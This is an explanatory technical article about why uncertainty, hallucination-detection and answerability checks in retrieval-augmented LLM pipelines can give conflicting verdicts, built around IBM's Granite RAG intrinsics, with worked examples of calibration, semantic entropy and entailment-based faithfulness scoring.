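# Conflicting Verdicts from Uncertainty, Hallucination and Answerability Checks in LLM Pipelines

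## Question-answering pipelines with several checks

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents that the system retrieves for that question. A manufacturer might use RAG with its product manuals, so that a customer can ask about a warranty in plain words and get a reply based on the manual rather than on the model's training data. The reply can still be wrong, or it can be correct but have no basis in the manual, which for some businesses is nearly as bad. Developers therefore add automatic checks. One estimates how likely the answer is to be correct, another compares the answer with the documents, and a third judges whether the documents contain enough information to answer the question.

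Those checks sometimes disagree about the same exchange. One of them may have made a mistake, but the three measure different things, so their verdicts can seem to contradict each other even when all of them are correct.

### From question to answer

A run through the pipeline starts with the user's question, which is often the latest turn of a longer conversation and may make little sense alone. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) is an IBM Research paper that raised the problem of conflicting checks for its own software. In its example, a user has been discussing Apple's chief executive and then types "and for Microsoft?". A rewriting step turns this into "Who is the CEO of Microsoft?" so that the retriever, the search component, can use it. The retriever then searches a large collection of text for the short passages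 that best match the question; in the IBM experiments it returned five. The pipeline gives the model the conversation, the passages and a standing instruction, and the model writes its answer.

A check can run before or after the model writes the answer. In IBM's tutorial on "corrective" RAG, the system grades the passages before the model writes anything, and if they are weak, irrelevant or from an untrustworthy source, it looks for better ones or refuses to answer. A check at this stage can use only the question and the passages. A later check can also examine the answer, sentence by sentence if necessary, but by then the system has spent the time and money to generate it.

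How the pipeline responds to a verdict is a separate decision. It may hold the answer back, search again with a reworded question, or send the question to a larger model. It may also only log the verdict, and this affects which conflicts people see.

### What the checks measure

A statement is faithful if the passages support it and factual if it is true. It can be either one without the other. If the manual misprints the warranty period, an answer that copies the misprint is faithful but false. An answer with the correct period, drawn from the model's training, is factual but unfaithful. People use the word "hallucination" for either failure, but in the IBM library it means a lack of support in the passages.

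A certainty score estimates the probability that the model's answer is correct, so it concerns factuality. Such scores are useful only if they are well calibrated, meaning that stated certainty matches observed accuracy. For example, about 75% of the answers with a score of 75% should be correct. An answerability verdict is a judgement about whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. It is based only on the question and the passages. An abstention is a reply that declines to answer, such as "I don't know".

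Many checks return a number and raise an alarm when it crosses a chosen threshold. Suppose a hallucination detector checks 100 answers, 20 of which are unfaithful, and raises 25 alarms, 15 of them correct. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Its recall, the share of unfaithful answers that it flags, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of faithful answers that it flags, is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are wrong, which is 10 out of 25, or 40%. If unfaithful answers became rarer and the detector did not change, its precision would fall while its false-alarm rate stayed the same.

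All of these figures depend on the threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly drawn bad case gets a more alarming score than a randomly drawn good one, with a tie counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect separation. A detector with a high AUROC can still have a poorly chosen threshold in a particular product.

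Two checks give conflicting verdicts when one flags an exchange and the other passes it. Since both verdicts may depend on thresholds, changing a threshold can create or remove a conflict even if the question, passages and answer stay the same.

### The IBM library

Danilevsky and colleagues wrote mainly about reuse rather than conflicts between checks. They argued that developers who work with language models have nothing like software libraries, whose reusable code and documented interfaces let strangers build on each other's work. They proposed "LLM intrinsics", a name taken from compilers. An intrinsic is a capability that a program can call through a stable interface, however it is implemented. The first library, from April 2025, had five intrinsics for RAG.

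Each is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for one task and added to a base model whose own weights stay fixed. All five use IBM's Granite 3.2 8B Instruct as the base model. The same model can therefore write an answer and then grade it with one of the adapters switched on.

| Component | Reads | Returns | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query rewriting | Conversation up to the question | The question as a standalone sentence | Before retrieval |
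| Certainty | Conversation up to the answer, or only up to the question; passages optional | One of ten percentages, from 5% to 95% | After generation, or before it |
| Hallucination detection | Conversation up to the answer; passages | A faithfulness score between 0 and 1 for each sentence of the answer | After generation |
| Answerability | Conversation up to the question; passages | "Answerable" or "unanswerable" | Before generation |
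| Citation | Conversation up to the answer; passages | For each sentence of the answer, the passage sentences that support it | After generation |

In the third row, a high score means that the passages support the sentence, and a low score means a suspected hallucination. The score is easy to read backwards because the component has "hallucination" in its name and the paper describes its output as a hallucination risk.

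The documentation of Mellea, an open-source Python library from IBM Research for calling these components, has examples simple enough to check by eye. In Mellea's *Intrinsics*, the answerability component gets the question "What is the square root of 4?" with a passage about the square root of 8, and returns "false". Practically any language model could answer the question unaided, but the verdict is correct because it concerns only the passage. In the hallucination detection example, the passage states that the purple bumble fish is the only yellow fish, and the component flags the sentence "Green bumble fish are also yellow." Here the passage contradicts the answer, while in other cases an answer lacks support because the passages don't address the matter.

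The five components share a base model, but the IBM team trained them on different data and for different targets. They trained the certainty adapter to reproduce the scores of a separate calibration method, and the hallucination adapter on labels of whether passages support sentences. Danilevsky and colleagues offer the citation component for answers from any model, but intend the certainty score only for answers from Granite 3.2 8B, with or without the adapter. A developer who switched to a stronger generator and kept all the checks could still use the citations as before, but would have no basis for trusting the certainty score.

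### What became of it

The library was preceded by IBM's *Granite RAG 3.0 8b*, a single experimental adapter that did both hallucination detection and citation for the previous generation of models. After the 2025 paper, the collection expanded to cover other base models. An early upload to IBM's public repository *rag-intrinsics-lib* contained query-rewriting adapters for Granite 3.3 8B and for gpt-oss, OpenAI's model with downloadable weights. IBM later expanded the repository to ten component folders, including one for asking the user a clarifying question and one for judging whether a passage is relevant.

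In March 2026 Mellea's team announced a reorganisation into three "Granite Libraries", at first for the small model granite-4.0-micro. Granite 4.1 followed on 29 April (IBM, *granite 4.1 8b*, 2026). According to IBM Research's *Building AI more like software*, the libraries are available for all Granite 4.1 models. The RAG Library contains query rewriting, answerability, hallucination detection and citation. Certainty scoring has moved to a Core Library of general-purpose functions, and a Guardian Library handles safety, factuality and policy compliance. However, according to Mellea's documentation, the passage-relevance component has no version for Granite 4.1.

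IBM also packages the adapters into one downloadable model called Granite Switch. *Granite Switch 4.1 3B Preview*, by the Hugging Face user antonpuz, reproduces IBM's description of the smallest version, which dates from May 2026 and has twelve adapters. One is called "factuality detection", but according to the description it checks responses against the sources in the context. That is closer to faithfulness, as the term is used above, so a developer who reads only the names could mistake it for a test of truth.

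iMagazine's *IBM wypuszcza modele Granite 4.2* (2026) reported that IBM released a newer generation of base models, Granite 4.2, in August 2026, in sizes of 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters. At the start of December, IBM's collection page, *Granite 4.2 Language Models*, listed the models in a range of file formats but no adapters, so the Granite 4.1 adapters appear to be the current set.

According to its project page, IBM's *Granite Switch* uses adapters that are "developed, tested, and published independently", and no adapter sees another's internal state. This lets a team replace one adapter without retraining the rest, but it also means that each adapter is tested alone. Separate benchmark results for the certainty and hallucination adapters do not show how often the two would contradict each other on the same answer.

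### Two puzzles and a warning

Danilevsky and colleagues noticed this difficulty in the first version of the library, writing that some combinations of components have "a good chance of producing puzzling outcomes". In their first example, an answer has a high certainty score but low faithfulness scores. In their second, the answerability component classifies the question as unanswerable, but the citation component finds plenty of support in the passages for the answer that the model then writes. They asked what such results might mean but did not pursue either case further.

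Based on these puzzles, the paper recommends caution in combining components, even where a combination is technically possible, because "the complexity of testing and interpreting the resulting behavior significantly increases" with each one a developer adds. The paper also examines one combination in detail, query rewriting with answerability, and finds that the two affect each other more than one would expect. That experiment did not include either puzzle, so the paper has no figures on how often the conflicts occur or which check tends to be at fault.

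The paper partly answers the first puzzle in its description of the certainty component. The IBM team explains that the score predicts overall correctness from the documents and the model's own knowledge, and that it can stay high when the model is correct but the answer is not in the documents. The design therefore allows high certainty with low faithfulness, but this does not show that any given instance is harmless.

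The second puzzle arises only if the developer has built the pipeline to record a verdict of "unanswerable" and let the model answer anyway. In the combination that the IBM team tested, this verdict stops the generator from running, and the user gets a fixed reply of "I don't know the answer". There is then no generated answer that could cite anything, so no conflict arises.

### One exchange, three verdicts

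An invented example illustrates the first puzzle and also involves answerability. A user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened. The retriever returns one passage, which gives the tower's height and designer but no dates. The pipeline still lets the model answer, and the model writes "1889". The scores below are also invented.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Certainty | 95% |
| Faithfulness | Near 0 |
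| Answerability | "Unanswerable" |

With ordinary thresholds, the exchange passes the certainty check and the other two checks flag it. All three results are correct. The tower did open in 1889, and the date is so widely known that a high probability of being correct is reasonable. The faithfulness score should be near 0 because the passage doesn't support "1889". The question is also correctly labelled "unanswerable", since that label means only that the passage doesn't contain enough information to answer it.

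How to handle the answer depends on the system's purpose. A general assistant should show it, perhaps with a note that the date does not come from the retrieved text. A customer-service agent that is allowed to repeat only what the company's documents contain should abstain, even if the answer is true.

The same three results could also come from different exchanges. If the model had written "1887", the year construction began, with the same 95% certainty, the answer would be false. The certainty component could still be working correctly, since even with perfect calibration, answers scored at 95% are wrong one time in twenty. If the model had instead written "1889" and the passage had mentioned that the first visitors climbed the tower during that year's world's fair, the passage would support the answer and both alarms would be false. Because the results are identical in all three cases,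 telling them apart requires reading the passage and, for the wrong date, checking an outside source.

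## How a certainty score is produced

At each step, a language model produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It has no built-in measure of whether its answers are correct, so most certainty scores start from those probabilities or from answers sampled with them. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) sorts 35 methods by the signal they use: token probabilities, agreement among several answers, the model's judgement of its own answer, or its internal activations.

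Many of these methods return a number that can be used to rank answers from doubtful to safe but is not a probability of being correct. Calibration converts this number into a probability, and IBM's certainty score depends on that step.

### Token probabilities

For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

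$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log P(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, x)$$

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is 0.36. Every extra token multiplies the result by a number below 1, so long answers get low scores just for being long. The usual remedy is to divide the sum of the log probabilities by the number of tokens, $L$, which here corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 0.71 per token.

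Entropy uses the whole distribution over possible next tokens $v$, and not only the token that the model picked:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v) \log p(v)$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely.

Both quantities measure how predictable the wording is, which is not quite what a developer wants to know. "1889" and "It opened in 1889" split the same probability, so a model can strongly favour one date and still give each phrasing a modest score. Earlier text also changes the scores. *LoRU* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) scored the same second-step answer twice, once after the first reasoning step and once alone. The earlier step raised the model's confidence in 63.7% of 1,042 cases, and such shifts appeared even when that step was wrong. The paper's method therefore ranks each token's uncertainty against that of the tokens just before it. This improved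 AUROC in 76.9% of 65 settings, but the average relative gain was only 5.5%.

### Agreement among sampled answers

Another approach is to ask the question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, introduced in 2023, groups the answers by meaning before it measures their spread. A small language-inference model compares answers in pairs and labels each pair as entailment (one implies the other), contradiction or neither. Answers with the same meaning go into one cluster. With $N$ samples, of which $n_c$ fall in cluster $c$, the entropy is:

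$$H = -\sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{N} \ln \frac{n_c}{N}$$

This is the discrete version, which estimates the probability of each meaning by counting answers, while the original also uses token probabilities (Wang, Wei and colleagues, *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, 2025).

Suppose a model is asked when the Eiffel Tower opened and gives five answers: "1889", "It opened in 1889", "In the spring of 1889", "1887" and "1900". The first three are compatible, so the clusters have sizes 3, 1 and 1. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.95. For five answers, entropy ranges from 0 when they all agree to ln 5, or about 1.61, when no two agree.

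The clustering rule can change the entropy. "In the spring of 1889" implies "1889", but not the reverse. A strict rule requiring entailment in both directions would put the third answer in its own cluster and raise the entropy to 1.33, even though the model's answers are the same. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule that also groups answers when neither contradicts the other.

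### Asking the model about its own answer

The third family needs no sampling. In P(True), the pipeline shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. A simpler method is to have the model write its confidence as a number. This works with commercial models that don't expose token probabilities, but the numbers are often too high. In an example from *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025), a model gives the wrong figure for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica and adds that it is "100% confident".

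Stated confidence is now decent in some models and poor in others. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions and measured the Brier score, the average of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Guessing among four options and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did much better, at 0.103, but five models did worse than guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. Developers can train a model to minimise this squared error. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes that approach and notes that prompting alone does not consistently remove overconfidence.

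Kang and colleagues compared methods from several families on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The table gives some of their AUROC values. LARS is a small model, trained on labelled answers, that takes the question, the answer and the token probabilities as input.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths | GPT-4o mini, trivia | GPT-4o mini, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
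| LARS | 0.861 | 0.834 | 0.852 | 0.840 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.813 | 0.735 |
| P(True) | 0.727 | 0.654 | 0.772 | 0.833 |
| Stated confidence | 0.759 | 0.579 | 0.836 | 0.652 |

The trained method performs best, as expected, since it is the only one that learned from labels. The order of the other three changes with the model and the task, so a developer choosing a method can't assume a published ranking will hold.

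In 2025 and 2026, semantic entropy and P(True) mostly serve as baselines for newer methods. Cao and colleagues combine the two by clustering the sampled answers, presenting the clusters as a multiple-choice question with "None of the above" added, and using the probability the model assigns to the answer being checked as its certainty score. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B, this method reached an AUROC of 0.927. Without the sampled alternatives, which essentially reduces it to P(True), it reached 0.832. Other recent work uses the model's activations. Wang and colleagues measure how widely the activations spread across ten sampled answers. With Llama 2 7B, their average AUROC was 0.764, barely above the 0.759 for semantic entropy.

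### Measuring calibration

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. To test whether a score of 75% really means 75%, researchers usually report the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins by stated certainty, compare the accuracy of each bin $B_m$ with its average certainty, and weight the gaps by the number of answers in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \left| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

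Here is an invented set of 100 answers.

| Stated certainty | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 36 | 90% | 0.05 |
| 75% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 0.10 |
| 35% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.08. This value depends on the choice of bins, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution. If the last two rows shared a bin, the overconfidence in one would partly cancel the underconfidence in the other, and the ECE would fall to 0.04 even though every answer and score stayed the same.

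A score can also have a low ECE without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Of these 100 answers, 71 are correct, so a component that returned 71% every time would have an ECE of zero.

Calibration is measured over a set of answers, so a calibrated score doesn't guarantee that any one answer is right. Four of the forty answers in the first row are wrong, and they have the same 95% score as the other thirty-six. Calibration also depends on which answers are in the set. Suppose a company's assistant is right 90% of the time about current products and 60% of the time about discontinued ones, and gives every answer a score of 75%. With equal numbers of each kind of question, the score is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is 15 points too low for current products and 15 points too high for discontinued ones.

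### Thermometer

IBM's adapter imitates a calibrator built with a method from Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*. That method extends temperature scaling, an older technique which divides the model's raw token scores $z_v$ by a number $\tau$, the temperature, before it converts them to probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_{v'} e^{z_{v'}/\tau}}$$

If "Yes" has a raw score of 2 and "No" a raw score of 0, and these are the only options, the probability of "Yes" is 88% at a temperature of 1 and 73% at a temperature of 2. A higher temperature lowers an overconfident model's certainty without changing which option is most probable.

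Finding the right temperature normally requires questions with known answers from the same task, which most developers don't have. Shen and colleagues instead trained a small network on many labelled tasks to predict a temperature from the model's internal representation of a question. For a new task, the temperature is the average of the network's predictions over a batch of unlabelled questions.

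On MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, using a network to set the temperature cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) of LLaMA-2-Chat 7B from 0.260 to 0.078. Tuning the temperature on each test subject's correct answers, which a fair test would not allow, gave 0.062, so the network came close to the best that temperature scaling could do.

Free-form answers need an extra step because they have no fixed list of options. The model is prompted to judge whether its own answer is correct, and the method then calibrates the probability of "Yes", much as in P(True). During training, an answer counts as correct if it is close enough to a reference answer by a text-similarity measure. On six free-form datasets, the average ECE fell from 0.127 to 0.065.

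Temperature scaling corrects the scale of the scores but adds no information about which answers are wrong. With two options and one temperature for the whole task, the answer with the highest raw probability of "Yes" still ranks first after scaling, even if it is wrong.

### IBM's certainty adapter

Danilevsky and colleagues trained their adapter to write the calibrator's output directly. After the base model answers, the pipeline appends a marker that opens a "certainty" turn, and the adapter writes one of ten values, from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 points. Each value is the midpoint of a 10-point range, so 95% presumably covers 90% to 100%.

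On MMLU, which the team kept out of the training data, the adapter's ECE averaged 0.064 across subjects, against 0.20 for the base model. In the worst subject it was 0.10, against 0.60. The low worst case is arguably more reassuring than the low average, since a good average doesn't rule out a large error in one subject. The average error is also smaller than the ten-point step between possible scores, so it could not fall much further without finer steps.

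The published calibration error was measured on MMLU, which consists of exam questions without retrieved passages, so it does not cover RAG. IBM offers the score for RAG because the training data included question answering from documents. A developer who wants to rely on a 75% score meaning a 75% chance of a correct answer in a RAG product would have to check it on questions and passages from that product.

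The IBM team also warns that the scores may look biased towards the middle. An 8-billion-parameter model is scoring its own answers, often on kinds of questions for which it had no feedback in training, so some caution in the scores is appropriate. Very low scores do occur on replies such as "I don't know", which the component does not count as a correct answer. The team describes the scores as "distributional quantities", so a question written to trick the model may get a surprising score.

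A single percentage covers both the passages and the model's own knowledge, so readers cannot tell from a score of 95% which of the two the answer came from.

The score is valid only for Granite 3.2 8B's own answers because the calibrator learned how often that model is correct when its internal signals look a certain way, and other generators differ in accuracy. Suppose Granite would get 55% of a group of questions right and a stronger model would get 85%. If the adapter gives the stronger model's answers a score of 55%, the score is 30 points too low, and the pipeline may withhold or reroute many good answers. The score can also be too high if the other generator is weak where Granite is strong.

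Shen and colleagues found that a Thermometer trained on the 7B version of LLaMA-2-Chat also improved the calibration of the 13B and 70B versions. In that experiment, each larger model supplied its own token probabilities and the 7B model supplied only the temperature. The experiment did not test the case where Granite grades another model's text.

### Confident errors

All of these methods have trouble detecting an error to which the model gives a high probability. Suppose the training data repeated a wrong date so often that the model gives it a probability of 97%. The token probability is then high, and the chance that five samples all repeat the date is 0.97⁵, or about 86%, so semantic entropy will usually be zero. P(True) is unlikely to help, because it relies on the same weights that produced the date.

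*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied such cases. It called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning as that answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew. Self-consistent errors did not, and in some cases became slightly more common. Larger models thus made fewer errors, but a greater share of their errors were self-consistent.

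For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy separated correct answers from varying errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but from self-consistent errors with an AUROC of only 0.46, slightly worse than chance. AUROC can fall below 0.5 here because the samples behind a self-consistent error all agree, while those behind a correct answer sometimes differ, so the correct answer can look less certain. P(True) dropped from 0.76 to 0.63. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, scored highest on both kinds of error but still dropped from 0.92 to 0.79.

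A model can also make high-certainty errors on questions it is able to answer correctly, so false beliefs are not the only cause. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, then changed the prompt until the model made mistakes. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty. The number of errors rated as certain depends partly on the settings. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), lowering a Mistral model's sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 produced more errors that semantic entropy rated as certain, as expected, since less randomness makes the samples differ less.

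Models that reason at length before answering make fewer errors, but their wrong answers are more likely to match. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, keeping the weights the same. Reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched in all ten comparisons, including from 38% to 51% for the 8B model on one set of mathematics problems. The share of problems on which the model was right less than half the time shrank by a factor of 2.7. Agreement between answers is therefore less useful for detecting the errors that remain. With one set of weights, a high token probability for the answer predicted a correct answer when reasoning was off and an error when it was on.

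Althoubi also cites a measurement by Ding (2026) on very hard science questions. When more than 80% of GPT-4.1's sampled answers agreed, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time. This figure is rough because students collected the data and did not record the exact model versions. The error rate would presumably be lower on easier questions.

A second model seems to help. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore added a probe on another model's activations, which raised the AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. This is still below the 0.92 that the original probe reached on errors that vary.

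## How faithfulness scores and answerability verdicts are produced

Certainty scores mostly start from the generating model's own signals, whereas a faithfulness score comes from comparing the answer with the passages. Any capable model can make that comparison, even if it didn't write the answer.

### Entailment

Many faithfulness detectors use a natural language inference (NLI) model, the same kind of model used to group sampled answers for semantic entropy. The detector treats the passage as the premise and a sentence of the answer as the hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis if anyone who accepts the premise must also accept the hypothesis.

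Suppose a manual states that a pump "has a three-year warranty that covers parts but not labour". This entails "Parts for the pump are under warranty for three years" and contradicts "The warranty covers labour". It neither entails nor contradicts "The warranty passes to a new owner if the pump is sold", so an inference model should label that pair neutral. A faithfulness check should flag the claim about labour, and also the claim about new owners even if the manufacturer does allow transfers.

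An inference model returns a probability for each label. The simplest faithfulness score is the probability of entailment, $e$, but *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness* (2023) got better results by subtracting the probability of contradiction, $c$. Two sentences with $e = 0.2$ get the same score from entailment alone, but if one is probably neutral ($c = 0.1$) and the other probably a contradiction ($c = 0.7$), $e - c$ gives them 0.1 and −0.5. According to the paper, a high probability of contradiction is a more reliable sign of unfaithfulness than a low probability of entailment.

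Standard natural language inference models need some adapting to score faithfulness. They were trained mostly on human-written text, but here they are applied to machine-generated text. Entailment is also strict, since the hypothesis must follow entirely from the premise. A closing line such as "Hope that helps!" therefore fails, even though it makes no claim that a passage could support. The 2023 paper added training examples to teach the model which statements to exempt.

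*Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes an entailment detector that IBM built by fine-tuning DeBERTa-v3-large, a small text-classification model, on two public inference datasets and about 22,500 synthetic examples. The detector uses two labels instead of three, so it presumably treats contradictions and unsupported claims as the same failure. Its average AUROC across nine test sets was 0.822, slightly above the 0.815 of a comparison model with 11 billion parameters. A version trained only on the synthetic examples averaged 0.748 and scored 0.487 on one test set, no better than guessing.

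### IBM's hallucination adapter

To train their hallucination adapter, Danilevsky and colleagues generated conversations based on passages from three public collections and used this entailment technique to label the answers for faithfulness. This avoided the cost of human labelling, but the adapter learned to reproduce another model's judgements, including its mistakes.

IBM's software splits an answer into numbered sentences, and the hallucination adapter returns a faithfulness range for each, such as 0.9 to 1.0, in steps of 0.1. It can also return "NA" when it cannot determine faithfulness, for example because the sentence is very short, or "unanswerable" when the sentence says that the documents don't answer the question. The answerability adapter also uses "unanswerable", but to mean that the passages don't contain the answer. If the passages contain the answer but the model replies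 "I can't find that in the manual", the correct outputs are "unanswerable" from the hallucination adapter and "answerable" from the answerability adapter.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what happened to Dennis Wilson, the Beach Boys' drummer, in 1983, and the answer has two sentences. The first says that he drowned in Marina del Rey while diving from a friend's boat, in almost the same words as the first of the three passages. The second says that forensic pathologists believed he had a shallow-water blackout just before his death, which none of the passages mentions. The paper gives the code but not the output. A working detector should score the drowning sentence high and the blackout sentence low, whether or not the pathologists did believe it.

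To get one verdict per answer when evaluating the adapter, the team counted an answer as hallucinated if at least one of its sentences scored below 0.1. This rule is lenient towards individual sentences, since one scoring 0.3 passes, but strict towards long answers. If each supported sentence has a 2% chance of wrongly scoring below 0.1, independently of the others, a fully supported answer of six sentences has an 11% chance of being wrongly flagged, and one of twenty sentences has a 33% chance.

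The test data was the question-answering part of RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which human annotators marked the unsupported words. About a third of the answers the adapter flagged were not hallucinated (a precision of 67.6%), and it missed almost a quarter of the hallucinated ones (a recall of 77.4%). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 72.2. GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt caught more of the hallucinated answers, with a recall of 90.6%, but two thirds of the answers it flagged were not hallucinated. A version of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned for the task in the RAGTruth paper reached an F1 of 68.2.

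The precision figure depends on which models wrote the answers. According to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), this part of RAGTruth has 5,767 answers from six models, and the share with at least one passage marked as hallucinated ranges from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama 2 7B. A developer whose generator rarely hallucinates should expect a larger share of flags to be false alarms than IBM found. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) also reports that the annotators left many hallucinated passages unmarked, so a detector that correctly flags one of them is scored as raising a false alarm. Some of the adapter's apparent false alarms may therefore be correct.

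Danilevsky and colleagues report no calibration error for the faithfulness score. Unlike a certainty of 75%, a faithfulness score of 0.75 can't be read as a frequency, so the passages may not support 75% of the sentences that receive it. Achintalwar and colleagues found that their detectors, a group that included the faithfulness detector, were often poorly calibrated and overconfident. A developer shouldn't compare the size of a certainty with the size of a faithfulness score, even when the two are displayed together.

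### Newer detectors

*SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov et al., 2026) tested several kinds of detector on the same part of RAGTruth. Some were judges, which are models that compare the text of the answer with that of the passages, and others were probes of a model's activations.

| Detector | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B judge, fine-tuned | 0.935 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini judge, prompted | 0.888 | 60.0 |
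| Probe, ensemble | 0.880 | 53.0 |
| Probe, attention pooling | 0.869 | 60.6 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large judge, fine-tuned | 0.816 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-4B judge, prompted | 0.761 | 43.9 |

IBM's F1 of 72.2, from April 2025, is about level with the best result in this table, though the comparison is rough because each team chose its own thresholds. That choice can affect F1 a good deal. For example, the ensemble probe ranks answers slightly better than the attention-pooling probe but has a much lower F1. The clearest pattern is that training helps. Fine-tuning raised the F1 of the same 4-billion-parameter model from 43.9 to 71.4, well above that of a much newer commercial model given only a prompt.

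Model size seems to matter less. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) had seven models process answers that other models had written, and trained detectors on the activations. The largest model had eighteen times as many parameters as the smallest, but each model's best AUROC on RAGTruth was between 0.814 and 0.837, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama slightly outperformed an 8-billion-parameter one. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter detector that explains each verdict, and it outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3 across 12 tasks. The detector in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) also explains its verdicts, which it bases on features inside the language model.

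These results may make the problem look closer to solved than it is, because tests with artificial errors can be far too easy. The activation-based detectors reached an AUROC of almost 1.0 on HaluEval, where much of the task is to spot a swapped name. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared five detectors on hallucinations that models produced naturally in RAG, and none got above an F1 of about 0.7. On one of its test sets, F1 was 0.09 to 0.23 lower when the retrieved text ran to more than 5,000 characters. Five long passages can exceed that length, so a detector's published accuracy may overstate how well it works in a pipeline that retrieves a lot of text.

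Many newer detectors mark the unsupported words rather than whole sentences. When a sentence is right except for one number, a single score for the sentence doesn't show which part is wrong. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) extends the approach to answers based on computer code and the output of software tools. Its 2-billion-parameter detector had an F1 of 0.689 for the marked text, against 0.642 for LettuceDetect, an earlier detector. On answers from coding agents it reached only 0.602, partly because those answers often contain new code, which is not supposed to be in the source. A serving system described by vLLM (2025), an open-source project for running language models, first filters out prompts that need no fact-checking, such as requests for fiction, then combines word-level detection with an entailment model that explains the flags.

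Parchiev and colleagues also measured how well uncertainty scores detect unfaithful answers. They had Qwen3-4B answer questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and computed the scores from the model's own signals. The best single score, average token entropy, separated supported from unsupported answers with an AUROC of 0.674. A combination of several scores reached 0.690, while the fine-tuned judge reached 0.870. Uncertainty is therefore only weakly related to faithfulness, so a certainty check and a faithfulness check will often disagree.

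### A scale that runs both ways

The IBM paper calls the hallucination adapter's output a "hallucination risk range", although high values mean low risk and the adapter is instructed to produce a "faithfulness score range". IBM's *Granite RAG Library*, which describes a 2026 version of the adapters, still uses "hallucination risk range".

Other IBM checks use the opposite convention. In Mellea's interface to the Guardian adapters, a score of 0.0 means no risk. According to IBM's *Granite Guardian Library*, a "yes" from the main adapter can mean that it has detected a risk, including a problem with a RAG answer.

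Suppose a dashboard displays "hallucination risk: 0.95" from the hallucination adapter next to "risk: 0.03" from a Guardian check. Both scores indicate that the sentence is well supported, but the labels make them appear to conflict. An automatic rule that raises an alarm above 0.5 would flag this supported sentence because of its 0.95 and pass an unsupported sentence that the adapter had scored 0.05.

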